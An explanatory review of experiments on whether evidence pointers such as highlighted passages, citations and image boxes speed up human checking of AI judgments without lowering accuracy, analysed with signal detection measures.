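# Do localized evidence pointers make human checks of AI judgments faster and more accurate?

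## What an evidence pointer is and how a human check is scored

An evidence pointer is a mark that directs a person checking an AI's judgment to a particular span of text or region of an image. Examples include a highlighted phrase, a quoted passage, a citation and a box drawn on an X-ray. Developers add evidence pointers because checking is slow. A language model can answer a question about a long document in seconds, but a person may need an hour to check the answer against the document.

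Suppose a town engineer has a 90-page consultants' report on a bridge and asks an AI system whether the consultants recommend replacing the bearings within two years. The system answers yes. Without a pointer, the engineer searches the file for "bearings", skims the chapters where the word appears and reaches a view after forty minutes. With a pointer, the file opens at page 61, where a sentence recommending replacement within two years is highlighted. The engineer reads three lines and accepts the answer after a minute. This check is faster, but it may not be more accurate. If page 74 makes the replacement conditional on an inspection that nobody has carried out yet, the answer is wrong, and an engineer who reads only page 61 will miss the error.

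In this example, the engineer is the reviewer, the person who decides whether an AI judgment is right. To measure the effect of the highlighting, an experimenter has to time the reviewer and score the decisions, and scoring them takes more care than counting the correct ones.

### Kinds of pointer

Highlighted input phrases are probably the most familiar kind of evidence pointer. Software usually estimates how much each input word contributed to the output, for instance by deleting the word and measuring how much the output changes, and then colours the highest-scoring words. Developers can also ask a language model to list the phrases that support its answer, but those phrases may not have influenced the answer, even if the list looks sensible.

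An extracted rationale is the part of an input presented as sufficient grounds for the judgment. Some researchers train two networks together, one to select a span of the input and the other to make the judgment from that span alone. Others have people mark the relevant spans and train a model to reproduce their markings. Researchers measure whether a rationale is sufficient separately from whether it helps a reviewer.

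Citations and verbatim quotes refer the reviewer to a source. Typically a search program fetches passages and labels each one, and the language model puts the labels beside the claims in its answer. A quote adds the source's exact words, which a program can check against the original. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking assistant built at Google DeepMind. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for each and picks out quotes, usually a couple of sentences long. A notice told users that the quoted text was certain to come from the web page but might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

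Some tools link each phrase of an AI's output to the place in the source it came from. For example, when a doctor reading an AI summary of a patient's record clicks on "stopped warfarin in March", the tool highlights the matching lines of the record. The tool either matches the phrase against the source after the summary is written or has the model give a location for each phrase as it writes.

On images, the usual pointers are boxes and heat maps. A box comes from a detector, a network trained on examples in which people outlined the target. The detector scores each suspicious region, and the software frames every region whose score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets but also frames more harmless objects. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) studies airport systems that mark possible explosives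 with red frames on X-ray images of cabin bags. Psychologists call such a frame a direct cue because it gives the location of the suspected target. The paper reports that current machines detect 75 to 90 percent of explosives, with a false alarm rate of 6 to 20 percent. A heat map, the image counterpart of highlighted words, colours each region by its estimated contribution to the output and has no hard edge.

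A doubt mark shows where the AI's output may be mistaken. Software can derive it from the low probability the model gave to a word, from disagreement among repeated answers to the same question, or from a second model trained to find errors. In the bridge case, a wavy line under "within two years" in the AI's answer would be a doubt mark, while the yellow sentence on page 61 is support.

### Pointers, verdicts and explanations

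A pointer often appears on screen with a verdict, a confidence score or a written explanation. The verdict is the AI's judgment, here the "yes" about the bearings. The confidence score is a number for how likely the verdict is to be right, and the explanation gives reasons for the verdict in prose. The highlighting on page 61 only marks a sentence. The engineer still has to read it and decide what follows from it.

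Jain and colleagues kept these parts separate in their assistant so they could show different groups of raters different combinations of search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. To calculate the confidence score, they ran the model 50 times on the same sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format, and took the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common rating.

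Pointers, explanations and verdicts sometimes overlap. An explanation can include citations, and a red frame on an X-ray also implies a verdict, since the software draws frames only where it has detected something suspicious. Many experiments also introduce a pointer and a verdict together. Their results show the combined effect, and a further comparison is needed to isolate the pointer's contribution.

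### Scoring a check

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong AI judgment or by rejecting a correct one. Signal detection theory provides measures for scoring these decisions. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the early 1950s for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. It treats one of two possible states as the signal and measures how well a person distinguishes it from the other. Here the signal is "the AI is wrong", and rejecting the judgment is the "yes" response.

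| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Catch (rate H) | Miss (rate 1 − H) |
| AI is right | Wrongful rejection (rate F) | Correct acceptance (rate 1 − F) |

The catch rate H is the share of wrong AI judgments that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The wrongful rejection rate F is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. If p is the share of AI judgments that are right, then the reviewer's overall accuracy is

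accuracy = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)H.

The weights are a problem when the AI is usually right, because p is then large and the reviewer's handling of the few wrong judgments barely changes the total.

In an invented example, the engineer's department checks 100 AI answers about its reports without highlighting, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. It then checks a comparable set with highlighting.

| | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
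|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 20 | 14 (H = 0.70) | 10 (H = 0.50) |
| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 16 (F = 0.20) | 12 (F = 0.15) |
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% |

The bottom row is the same with and without highlighting because two changes cancelled out. With highlighting, the reviewers accepted ten wrong answers instead of six, but they also rejected four fewer right ones. This balance depends on how often the AI is right. If the reviewers' error rates in each condition stayed the same but only half of the answers were right, highlighting would lower accuracy from 75 percent to 67.5 percent. If 95 percent were right, it would raise accuracy from 79.5 percent to about 83 percent. A reviewer who accepted all 100 of the original answers unread would score 80 percent, better than either column, with a catch rate of zero.

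That unread approval would also be very fast. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, leave time out of their scores in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* because the candidate who passes on the AI's output without reading it always finishes first. Time saved counts in a pointer's favor only if H has not fallen.

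Looking at H alone is no better. As Peh and colleagues point out, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only the errors people catch. The two rates should therefore be considered together. Signal detection theory combines them into two further numbers, one for how well the reviewer distinguishes correct judgments from incorrect ones and one for how ready the reviewer is to reject.

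Both need a conversion called z. Draw the standard bell curve, with its mean at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For any share between 0 and 1, z is the point on the horizontal axis that has that share of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

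d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In the model behind these measures, every AI judgment arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong judgments arouse more on average, but the bell curves of suspicion for right and wrong judgments overlap. The reviewer rejects any judgment that arouses more suspicion than a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell right judgments from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the point where the curves cross.

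A positive c means that a reviewer leans towards answering "no", which here means "I see no error", so a reviewer with a high c is lenient. Strictness, the general readiness to reject, rises as c falls. In the invented case, d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.04 with highlighting and c rises from 0.16 to 0.52, which means the reviewers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and also more lenient.

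Reviewers may miss errors because they are lenient or because they look at the wrong evidence, and these problems call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty. Their ability to see faults has mostly not declined, and remedies that make them readier to report faults would fail if it had. If a pointer made reviewers lenient, a reminder about the stakes might help, but it would probably do little if the pointer left them looking at the wrong evidence.

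Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses two imaginary people to show how much accuracy can mislead about ability. They take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 percent of the new ones, so 84 percent of their answers are correct. The other recognises 98 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 50 percent of the new ones, so 74 percent are correct. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they remember equally well, but the second says "old" more readily.

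Real reviewers of AI advice do much worse than that. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human decisions in 10 datasets, on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people's own first opinion clashed with AI advice that was wrong, they kept their opinion in 80 percent of cases. As a catch rate that sounds healthy. But when the advice that clashed with their opinion was right, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, so their wrongful rejection rate was 66 percent. Together the two figures give a d′ of roughly 0.4. These people were stubborn more than they were watchful, and the 80 percent alone would never have revealed it. (The figures cover only cases of initial disagreement, which are presumably harder than average.)

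How strict should a reviewer be? That depends on the stakes and on the AI. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule. A reviewer should reject once the evidence is β* times as likely to come from a wrong judgment as from a right one, where

β* = [p / (1 − p)] × [(value of accepting a right one + cost of rejecting it) / (value of catching a wrong one + cost of missing it)].

With 80 right answers for every 20 wrong ones, the first factor is 4. If catching an error matters four times as much as accepting a correct answer, the second factor is ¼ and the best cut-off is neutral (c = 0). If the AI improves and the stakes stay the same, the reviewer should become more lenient. Becoming less strict is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but a lower d′ makes the reviewer's checks worse whatever the stakes.

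d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the two spreads of suspicion are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that plain yes-or-no answers can't show whether they are. If wrong answers vary more than right ones in how suspicious they look, d′ is higher for lenient reviewers, so a pointer that only made people more accepting could appear to have sharpened their judgment. Small samples are also a problem. A reviewer who catches five out of five wrong answers has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. A common repair adds half a catch and one trial to the counts, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92, and makes the same adjustment to F.

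The most important caution in reading published experiments is that many report only a group's mean H and mean F, and a d′ calculated from those means is approximate. In Wixted's example, two people each have a d′ of about 2, but their mean H of 0.91 and mean F of 0.33 give a d′ of about 1.8. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling people only when their sensitivity and bias are similar. *Using a multinomial tree model for detecting mixtures in perceptual detection* likewise reports that averaging individual model estimates gives different results from fitting the model once to the pooled data.

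### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting an AI judgment that is wrong. Every miss in the scoring table is a case of it, so its rate is 1 − H. (Some researchers use the word more narrowly. For Peh and colleagues it is a cut-off too lenient for the stakes.)

One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search and judgment. Psychologists were studying it in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid gave no prompt. The engineer could make either error, by accepting page 61 without question or by never thinking to look at page 74.

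Complacency, a related idea, is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Researchers had mostly treated it and automation bias as separate topics until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This matters for pointers because an organisation that buys a tool to speed up checking will often give its reviewers more to check.

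A miss does not prove automation bias, however, because some questions are hard for both people and machines, and the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. Jain and colleagues had raters judge whether sentences were factually accurate. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were right only 61.5 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore call it over-reliance only when assisted raters do worse on such sentences than unassisted raters. Tests of any pointer likewise need to compare the catch rate with the mark to the catch rate without it.

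### Three views of what pointers do

The most hopeful view is that a pointer spares reviewers the search without interfering with their judgment, so checks get faster while H and F stay the same or improve. Sceptics reply that a pointer makes any answer look well supported, even when it isn't, so both F and H fall. Another worry is that reviewers look only where the pointer directs them and miss errors whose evidence is elsewhere, such as on page 74.

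## The case that pointers save reading time without loss of accuracy

A reviewer checking an AI's answer against a long document has to find the relevant passage and then decide what it means. Finding the passage usually takes most of the time. With a pointer, the engineer in the bridge example reads the same sentence sooner. If that sentence is enough to answer the question, the engineer's decision should be just as accurate.

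A stronger version of the argument is that pointers lead reviewers to catch more errors, because many reviewers would not check at all without them. Checking can be hard even for people who read sources for a living. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) studied academic researchers who use language models and found that unclear sourcing was one of the obstacles these researchers faced.

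### The price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort of each strategy against what they expect to gain from it. A person who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, verify the answer, or rely on it, which takes no effort. Anything that makes verification easier should therefore make it more common and overreliance rarer.

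To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the engineer's time is worth a dollar a minute, the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and an undetected error costs $200. A forty-minute search that catches 70 percent of errors saves 0.2 × 0.7 × $200 = $28 on average but costs $40, so the engineer skips it and catches nothing. A one-minute look at a highlighted sentence might catch only 50 percent of errors, but it saves $20 on average and costs $1. The engineer now checks every answer, and the catch rate rises from zero to 50 percent. (Wrongly rejecting correct answers would reduce the value of both kinds of check.) An experiment that makes everyone in the comparison group do the full search would miss this benefit.

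Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often whether or not the AI explained them. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further. Overreliance also fell when the experimenters paid more for correct answers, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines automatically.

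The same account can explain why AI explanations did not reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments. In some of these, people answered questions about a short passage, and the AI's written explanation took about as much effort to read as the passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that such an explanation saves no effort, so people have no new reason to check. By this reasoning, a pointer should help most when the document is long and the passage that settles the question is short.

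People should check sources more often when each check takes less time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, had 26 writers, journalists and other creative professionals edit scripts about climate change using two versions of an AI assistant. In both versions, a numbered badge beside each quote opened the source document. The second version also underlined each quote in a colour that showed how closely it matched the source, and clicking the quote opened the source at the exact passage. In a 20-minute task, people made an average of 1.31 source visits lasting under 30 seconds with the second version, against 0.35 with the first. They also hovered over citations six times as often, but nearly all of those hovers were on the coloured underlines, which the first version lacked. Total visits to sources did not rise significantly.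 Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the extra checks caught any errors, and because the second version added both the colours and the links to exact passages, either could have prompted the short visits.

### What a pointer has to contain

A quick check is useful only if it can show whether the AI is right. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A highlighted sentence can prove that a language model's output is right even if it had no influence on that output.

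They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, a piece of evidence that makes a hard problem easy to check. One such problem is whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The time needed to find a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a proposed one only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. Similarly, following a path drawn through a maze is much quicker than finding it.

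Few explanations in the published experiments let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results and checked whether the human and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 they did not. In another three they did, but people did as well with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. The other five were clear successes, and they were also the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they made those judgments when the experiments' results were already public.

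Fok and Weld's theory also distinguishes useful text highlights from useless ones. If an AI judges that a film review is positive and highlights "wonderful", the reader learns which word influenced the AI but can't confirm the judgment from it, because the review may go on to say that the wonderful cast was wasted. If an AI gives the year a treaty was signed and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that states the year, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Fok and Weld call this second case a rare exception among the tasks that researchers had studied. But it is the usual case for tools that extract facts from documents, and such tools have spread widely since Fok and Weld wrote.

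Even a good certificate may prove only that something exists, not that it is absent. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a dead end doesn't prove that it has none. In the same way, page 61 of the bridge report can show that the consultants recommended replacing the bearings, but no single page can show that they attached no conditions. The argument for pointers is therefore strongest for answers that one passage can establish and weakest for answers that depend on the whole document.

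### Three passages instead of a full article

In the most direct test, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency had 162 people check answers that an AI had extracted from news articles. Each person judged 15 answers, five from each of three articles about conserving threatened animals. The answers gave the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

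The AI, an open-weight model called GPT-OSS:20B, got all 15 answers right, so the experimenters prompted it to write plausible wrong versions as well. On average, 30 percent of the answers people saw were wrong. For an article about capercaillie, a large grouse, the wrong version placed the study in Alberta instead of Scotland.

The participants, whom the experimenters recruited online, formed three groups of 54. One group had the full article as a PDF, which they could search. Another saw only three paragraphs, which the experimenters had selected with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The query here combined the AI's answer with the name of the field, such as "location of the study". The last group read an explanation by the same language model, which the experimenters had prompted to justify the answer. (For wrong answers it sometimes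 explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the experimenters left those explanations in.)

The first three rows of this table are the results that Irons and colleagues report. The other rows are derived from them.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
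| Catch rate H (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Wrongful rejection rate F (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Sensitivity d′ (derived) | about 2.0 | about 1.9 | about 1.8 |
| Criterion c (derived; lower is stricter) | about 0.35 | about 0.07 | about 1.15 |

Among answers that people judged correctly, the passages cut the time per answer by 28 percent and the explanations by 45 percent. Both reductions were statistically significant. The differences in overall accuracy were not (p = 0.08), but Irons and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed a drop of two or three points. People were about equally confident in all three groups, and those with passages or explanations found the work less demanding.

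On these figures alone, the explanations look like a bargain, with nearly half the time saved for five points of accuracy. The derived rows tell a different story. The acceptance rate has the same formula as accuracy, except that misses take the place of catches. With 70 percent of answers right,

accuracy = 0.7(1 − F) + 0.3H

acceptance = 0.7(1 − F) + 0.3(1 − H).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F and leaves

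H = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the full article this gives 0.5 + 0.142/0.6, or about 0.74, and substituting that into the first line gives an F of about 0.09. These estimates are uncertain because they come from group averages, but their order agrees with a separate test that Irons and colleagues ran on the wrong answers alone. People with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than people with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or people with passages (by 1.78).

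People who read the AI's explanations therefore missed about three in five errors. They were only slightly worse than the other groups at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of 1.8, against 1.9 and 2.0), but they were less strict and accepted almost everything. People with passages were the strictest of the three groups and seem to have caught at least as many errors as people with the whole article.

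The passages made checking faster without lowering the catch rate, which is good evidence for the hopeful view of pointers, but they seem to have raised wrongful rejections from about 9 to 16 percent. If putting each wrongful rejection right took another 46 seconds with the full article, the additional seven per hundred right answers would add about three seconds per answer, much less than the 13 seconds saved. Correcting a record or asking a colleague would take longer.

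The reservation matters more if the AI is usually right, as it was before the experimenters added errors. If 95 percent of the answers were correct and the catch and wrongful rejection rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 90 percent with the full article, 84 percent with passages and 95 percent with explanations. Explanations would give the highest accuracy even though people who used them still missed most of the errors. If half the answers were wrong, accuracy would be 82 percent with either the full article or passages and 69 percent with explanations. These figures only illustrate the effect of the error rate, because people would probably become less strict as they learned that the AI was reliable.

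Irons and colleagues use a finding from older research on automation to explain the contrast. People usually perform better when a machine gathers information for them, but when it also makes the decision, they disengage and become worse at noticing its mistakes. The passages only gathered information, whereas the explanations usually argued for a verdict. People who read the explanations also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.1 with the full article and 4.3 with passages. However, they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted their evidence.

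### Answers that combine several passages

The case for passages weakens when an answer draws on more than one part of an article. Irons and colleagues classed nine of the 15 answers as lists or summaries and the rest, which gave the location or the technology, as simple. On simple answers, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.08).

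The errors that people made with passages were probably rejections of correct answers. On lists and summaries, they accepted significantly fewer answers than people with the full article did. If an answer names four threats to a bird and the three paragraphs on screen mention only three, the fourth may be elsewhere in the article. A reader who can't look has to guess, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people in this position preferred to reject. Adding a link to the full text might prevent some of these rejections, but following it would use up some of the time saved. Nobody in this experiment had such a link.

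Irons and colleagues ran this comparison as a post hoc exploration, so it needs repeating. Its result does agree with Fok and Weld's theory, since a single paragraph can be enough to verify a location but is rarely enough to verify a summary.

The design favoured the passages in two other ways. First, most of the planted errors contradicted the article outright, so a relevant paragraph was likely to expose them. A swap of drones for camera traps is easier to spot than a correctly copied figure attached to the wrong year. Second, the experimenters dropped a participant's results for an article if the participant had the PDF and never opened it, had passages or explanations and opened them for fewer than four of the five answers, or finished all five answers in under 30 seconds. They replaced participants who lost two or more articles this way. The results therefore describe people who use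 the evidence they are given, which many people in an office may not do.

### Tables and short posts

An earlier experiment found a similar saving with links from text to a table. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method for generating reports from structured data. Where a number such as "30" would go, the language model writes the name of the table cell that holds it, and a separate program fills in the value. When a reader hovers over the number, the software shows a label identifying the cell and highlights it in the table. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right cell more than 99 percent of the time on a sample of basketball reports.

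Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to check summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. Each person judged two summaries with links and two without, and each summary had an even chance of containing an error. People took 1.98 minutes on average with links and 2.50 minutes without, about 20 percent less. They were equally likely to identify errors with or without the links. They felt slightly more confident with the links and found the work easier.

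The finding of equal accuracy is fairly weak evidence that the links preserve accuracy. Each person checked two summaries, and half of the summaries were wrong, so each condition had only about 60 wrong summaries, too few to rule out a ten-point drop in the catch rate. The errors were also of a kind that the links could reveal, because the experimenters created them by replacing a reference to one cell with a reference to another that held a similar value. In a practice example, the text credited the player Stephen Curry with 38 points, and hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correct number can still be wrong. If a summary gave the right score but named the wrong winner, a link from the score to the table would be accurate, and the reader would have to notice the mistake unaided.

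Professionals who already work quickly have less to gain. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 content moderators at Snapchat to judge whether posts broke the platform's rules on abuse. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending phrases marked and labelled, for example as the target of the abuse or as a dehumanising comparison. No moderator saw the same post twice, and the experimenters varied the order of the conditions.

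The marked phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the average time, which comes to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The description of the rule, which gave a reason but no location, saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Because the marked phrases also had a label, it's not clear how much of the benefit came from the location and how much from the label.

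Calabrese and colleagues also deliberately included mistakes in the marks. In each condition, 10 percent of the posts broke no rule, although the tool presented them as violations. Each of the 25 moderators saw 80 such posts per condition, giving about 2,000 chances to catch a wrong AI judgment in each, many more than in the basketball experiment. Another 10 percent broke a rule but came with a faulty explanation. Accuracy did not change significantly on either kind of post, so experienced reviewers, at least, could use the marks without being misled by the faulty ones.

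The moderators could do so partly because the posts were short. The whole text was in front of them, and some said afterwards that they still had to read it to understand the marked phrases in context. Reading the full post protects accuracy but limits the time that marked phrases can save. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with marked phrases, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. The three who slowed down had worked with the marked phrases first, before they were used to the posts, which differed from the ones they normally review.

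Some of the time saved in all these experiments may come from having less to read. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, found that paid online fact-checkers completed more assessments when they worked from summaries of the evidence. A summary also cuts reading time, even though it doesn't direct the reviewer to a passage in the source. A pointer has the advantage of showing the reviewer the source's own words.

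### Reports of clinical trials

Medical researchers tried highlights on long documents well before today's language models. When they combine the results of many clinical trials in a systematic review, they have to judge whether each trial's design could have biased its results, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. They also record the text that supports each judgment. This takes experienced reviewers around 20 minutes per trial report, and two people usually do it independently.

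In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski and colleagues (2019) tested RobotReviewer, a program that suggests bias judgments and highlights supporting sentences. Forty-one volunteers, most of them experienced, each assessed four trial reports, two with the suggestions and two without, in random order. They took an average of 755 seconds with the suggestions and 824 seconds without, a difference of 8 percent. Adjusting for how fast each person worked gave an estimated saving of 25 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 38 percent). The two figures differ because the adjusted one compares times as ratios, which reduces the influence of a few very long assessments.

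Part of this saving came from marking text rather than reading it, because reviewers had to mark the supporting text themselves without the program but only had to correct existing marks with it. The effect on accuracy is also unclear, because Soboczenski and colleagues did not compare the final judgments with an independent standard. Reviewers left 91 percent of the program's judgments unchanged, which could mean that the program was usually right or that reviewers accepted its suggestions without checking them. Soboczenski and colleagues think the reviewers were paying attention, since reviewers still took more than 12 minutes per report and edited more than a third of the highlights. But one participant warned that reviewers might "only focus on suggested text, not full text".

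A later trial, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), measured accuracy when teams used RobotReviewer on reviews they were already carrying out. For each of 145 studies, one of two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form with the program's suggestions filled in, and the other received a blank form. Assessments were accurate 88.8 percent of the time with the program and 90.2 percent without it. This met the trial's standard for being no worse, though the confidence interval ranged from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of six or seven.

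The time saving was less certain than in 2019. Reviewers finished 1.4 minutes sooner on average with the program, but the interval ran from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost. Only seven of the trial's 15 teams completed it, and their members used the program in very different ways, so the trial could neither confirm the earlier saving nor rule it out.

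## The case that pointers make wrong answers more convincing

Careful writers usually check a source before they cite it, so a busy reviewer may accept an answer because it has a highlighted sentence or a numbered citation, and barely read the passage behind it. The engineer in the bridge example might glance at the yellow sentence on page 61, spot the word "replacement" and approve the "yes". A heat map over the wrong part of a medical scan could have the same effect. On this view, pointers save time partly because reviewers skip checks.

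*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect citations to make an AI's answers more convincing. The first is social proof, the tendency to accept what other people seem to endorse. A citation makes it look as if somebody besides the AI supports the answer. The second draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone means monitoring them less. A citation gives people a way to monitor the AI, and they may find that reassuring even if they never use it.

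If this is right, F and H should fall together, and a pointer to an irrelevant source should persuade people nearly as well as a good one.

### Coloured facts in a chain of reasoning

The most direct evidence comes from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), which introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a language model to mark the facts it uses. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes a step-by-step answer, putting the matching tag around each phrase that draws on one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a coloured phrase in the answer back to the matching fact in the question. The prompt includes eight worked examples of this format. In the examples they tagged by hand, Nguyen and colleagues counted a phrase as a key fact if the question could not be answered without it.

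They then tested whether the colours help people check answers. They chose 120 highlighted responses, half right and half wrong, to arithmetic problems and to questions about short passages, and made a copy of each without the tags. Sixty-three undergraduate and graduate students were randomly assigned to see either only highlighted responses or only plain ones, and each judged ten. Students could not use scratch paper or outside sources and had to decide within two minutes. Since the wording was the same in both versions, the comparison isolates the effect of the colours.

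| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per response | 47.26 | 62.38 |
| Right answers accepted | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers caught (H) | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Right answers rejected (F, derived) | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Sensitivity d′ (derived) | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |
| Criterion c (derived; lower is stricter) | about 0.45 | about 0.11 |

Highlights cut checking time by 24 percent, and students accepted more of the right answers. But students missed 45 percent of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28 percent without them.

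One of the wrong answers that students accepted shows how this can happen. The question asks how long a fog bank takes to cover a city 85 miles across if it covers 5 miles every 241 minutes. The model correctly divided 85 by 5 to get 17, but then gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Students can use the matching colours to confirm that the model copied 241, 5 and 85 correctly, but not to check the multiplication. In another accepted error, the model overlooked one of a football kicker's three field goals and left it unhighlighted. The student may not have looked at that field goal, so the experiment can't fully separate false reassurance from misdirected attention.

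### How reliable the AI has to be

Highlights helped on right answers and hurt on wrong ones, so their effect on overall accuracy depends on p, the share of answers that are right. From the students' results,

accuracy with highlights = 0.8448p + 0.5483(1 − p)

accuracy without highlights = 0.7882p + 0.7221(1 − p).

Highlights raise overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time. At that rate, the gain when the AI is right equals the loss when it is wrong (0.0566p = 0.1738(1 − p), where p is the share of AI answers that are right). When half the answers are right, as in the experiment, highlights lower overall accuracy from 75.5 to 69.7 percent.

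Nguyen and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how accurately people would check answers on 17 standard tests of language models. Because the models answered at least 80 percent of questions correctly on most of these tests, people's estimated accuracy was higher with highlights, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Part of this difference arose because the tagging prompt also made the models more accurate. On SpartQA, a spatial reasoning test on which the models did much worse, people's estimated accuracy was about two points lower with highlights.

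Suppose an office checks 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If its reviewers performed like the students, they would catch about 27 of the 50 errors with highlights and 36 without. They would reject about 147 right answers with highlights and 201 without. Highlights would cut the work from about 17 hours to 13 and raise overall accuracy from 78.5 to 83 percent. But anyone who relied on the approved answers would be worse off, because 2.7 percent of them would be wrong instead of 1.8 percent.

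If correcting a wrongful rejection takes ten minutes, the highlights save the office about 13 hours in all, but it misses nearly nine more errors. The highlights are then worth having only if a missed error does less harm than losing about an hour and a half of work, which might be true for a product catalogue but is certainly not true for a bridge.

These projections don't account for reviewers becoming less strict when the AI is more reliable, so the real catch rates could be lower, with or without highlights.

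### Leniency or poorer judgment

With highlights, the students were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a lower d′) and more lenient (a higher c). In signal detection theory, the definitions of these measures imply that z(H) = d′/2 − c, where H is the share of wrong answers caught, so the effect of each change can be estimated. If the students with highlights had kept the higher d′ of 1.4 and only become more lenient, they would have caught about 60 percent of the wrong answers. Leniency therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 17 points by which the catch rate fell. This fits the idea that people treat a pointer as a general reason to accept an answer.

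The scoring complicates that reading. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a rejection, reasoning that a person who can't verify an answer in two minutes has little confidence in it. Running out of time on a wrong answer therefore counted as correctly rejecting it. Students without highlights were slower and presumably ran out of time more often, which would make them look stricter than they were.

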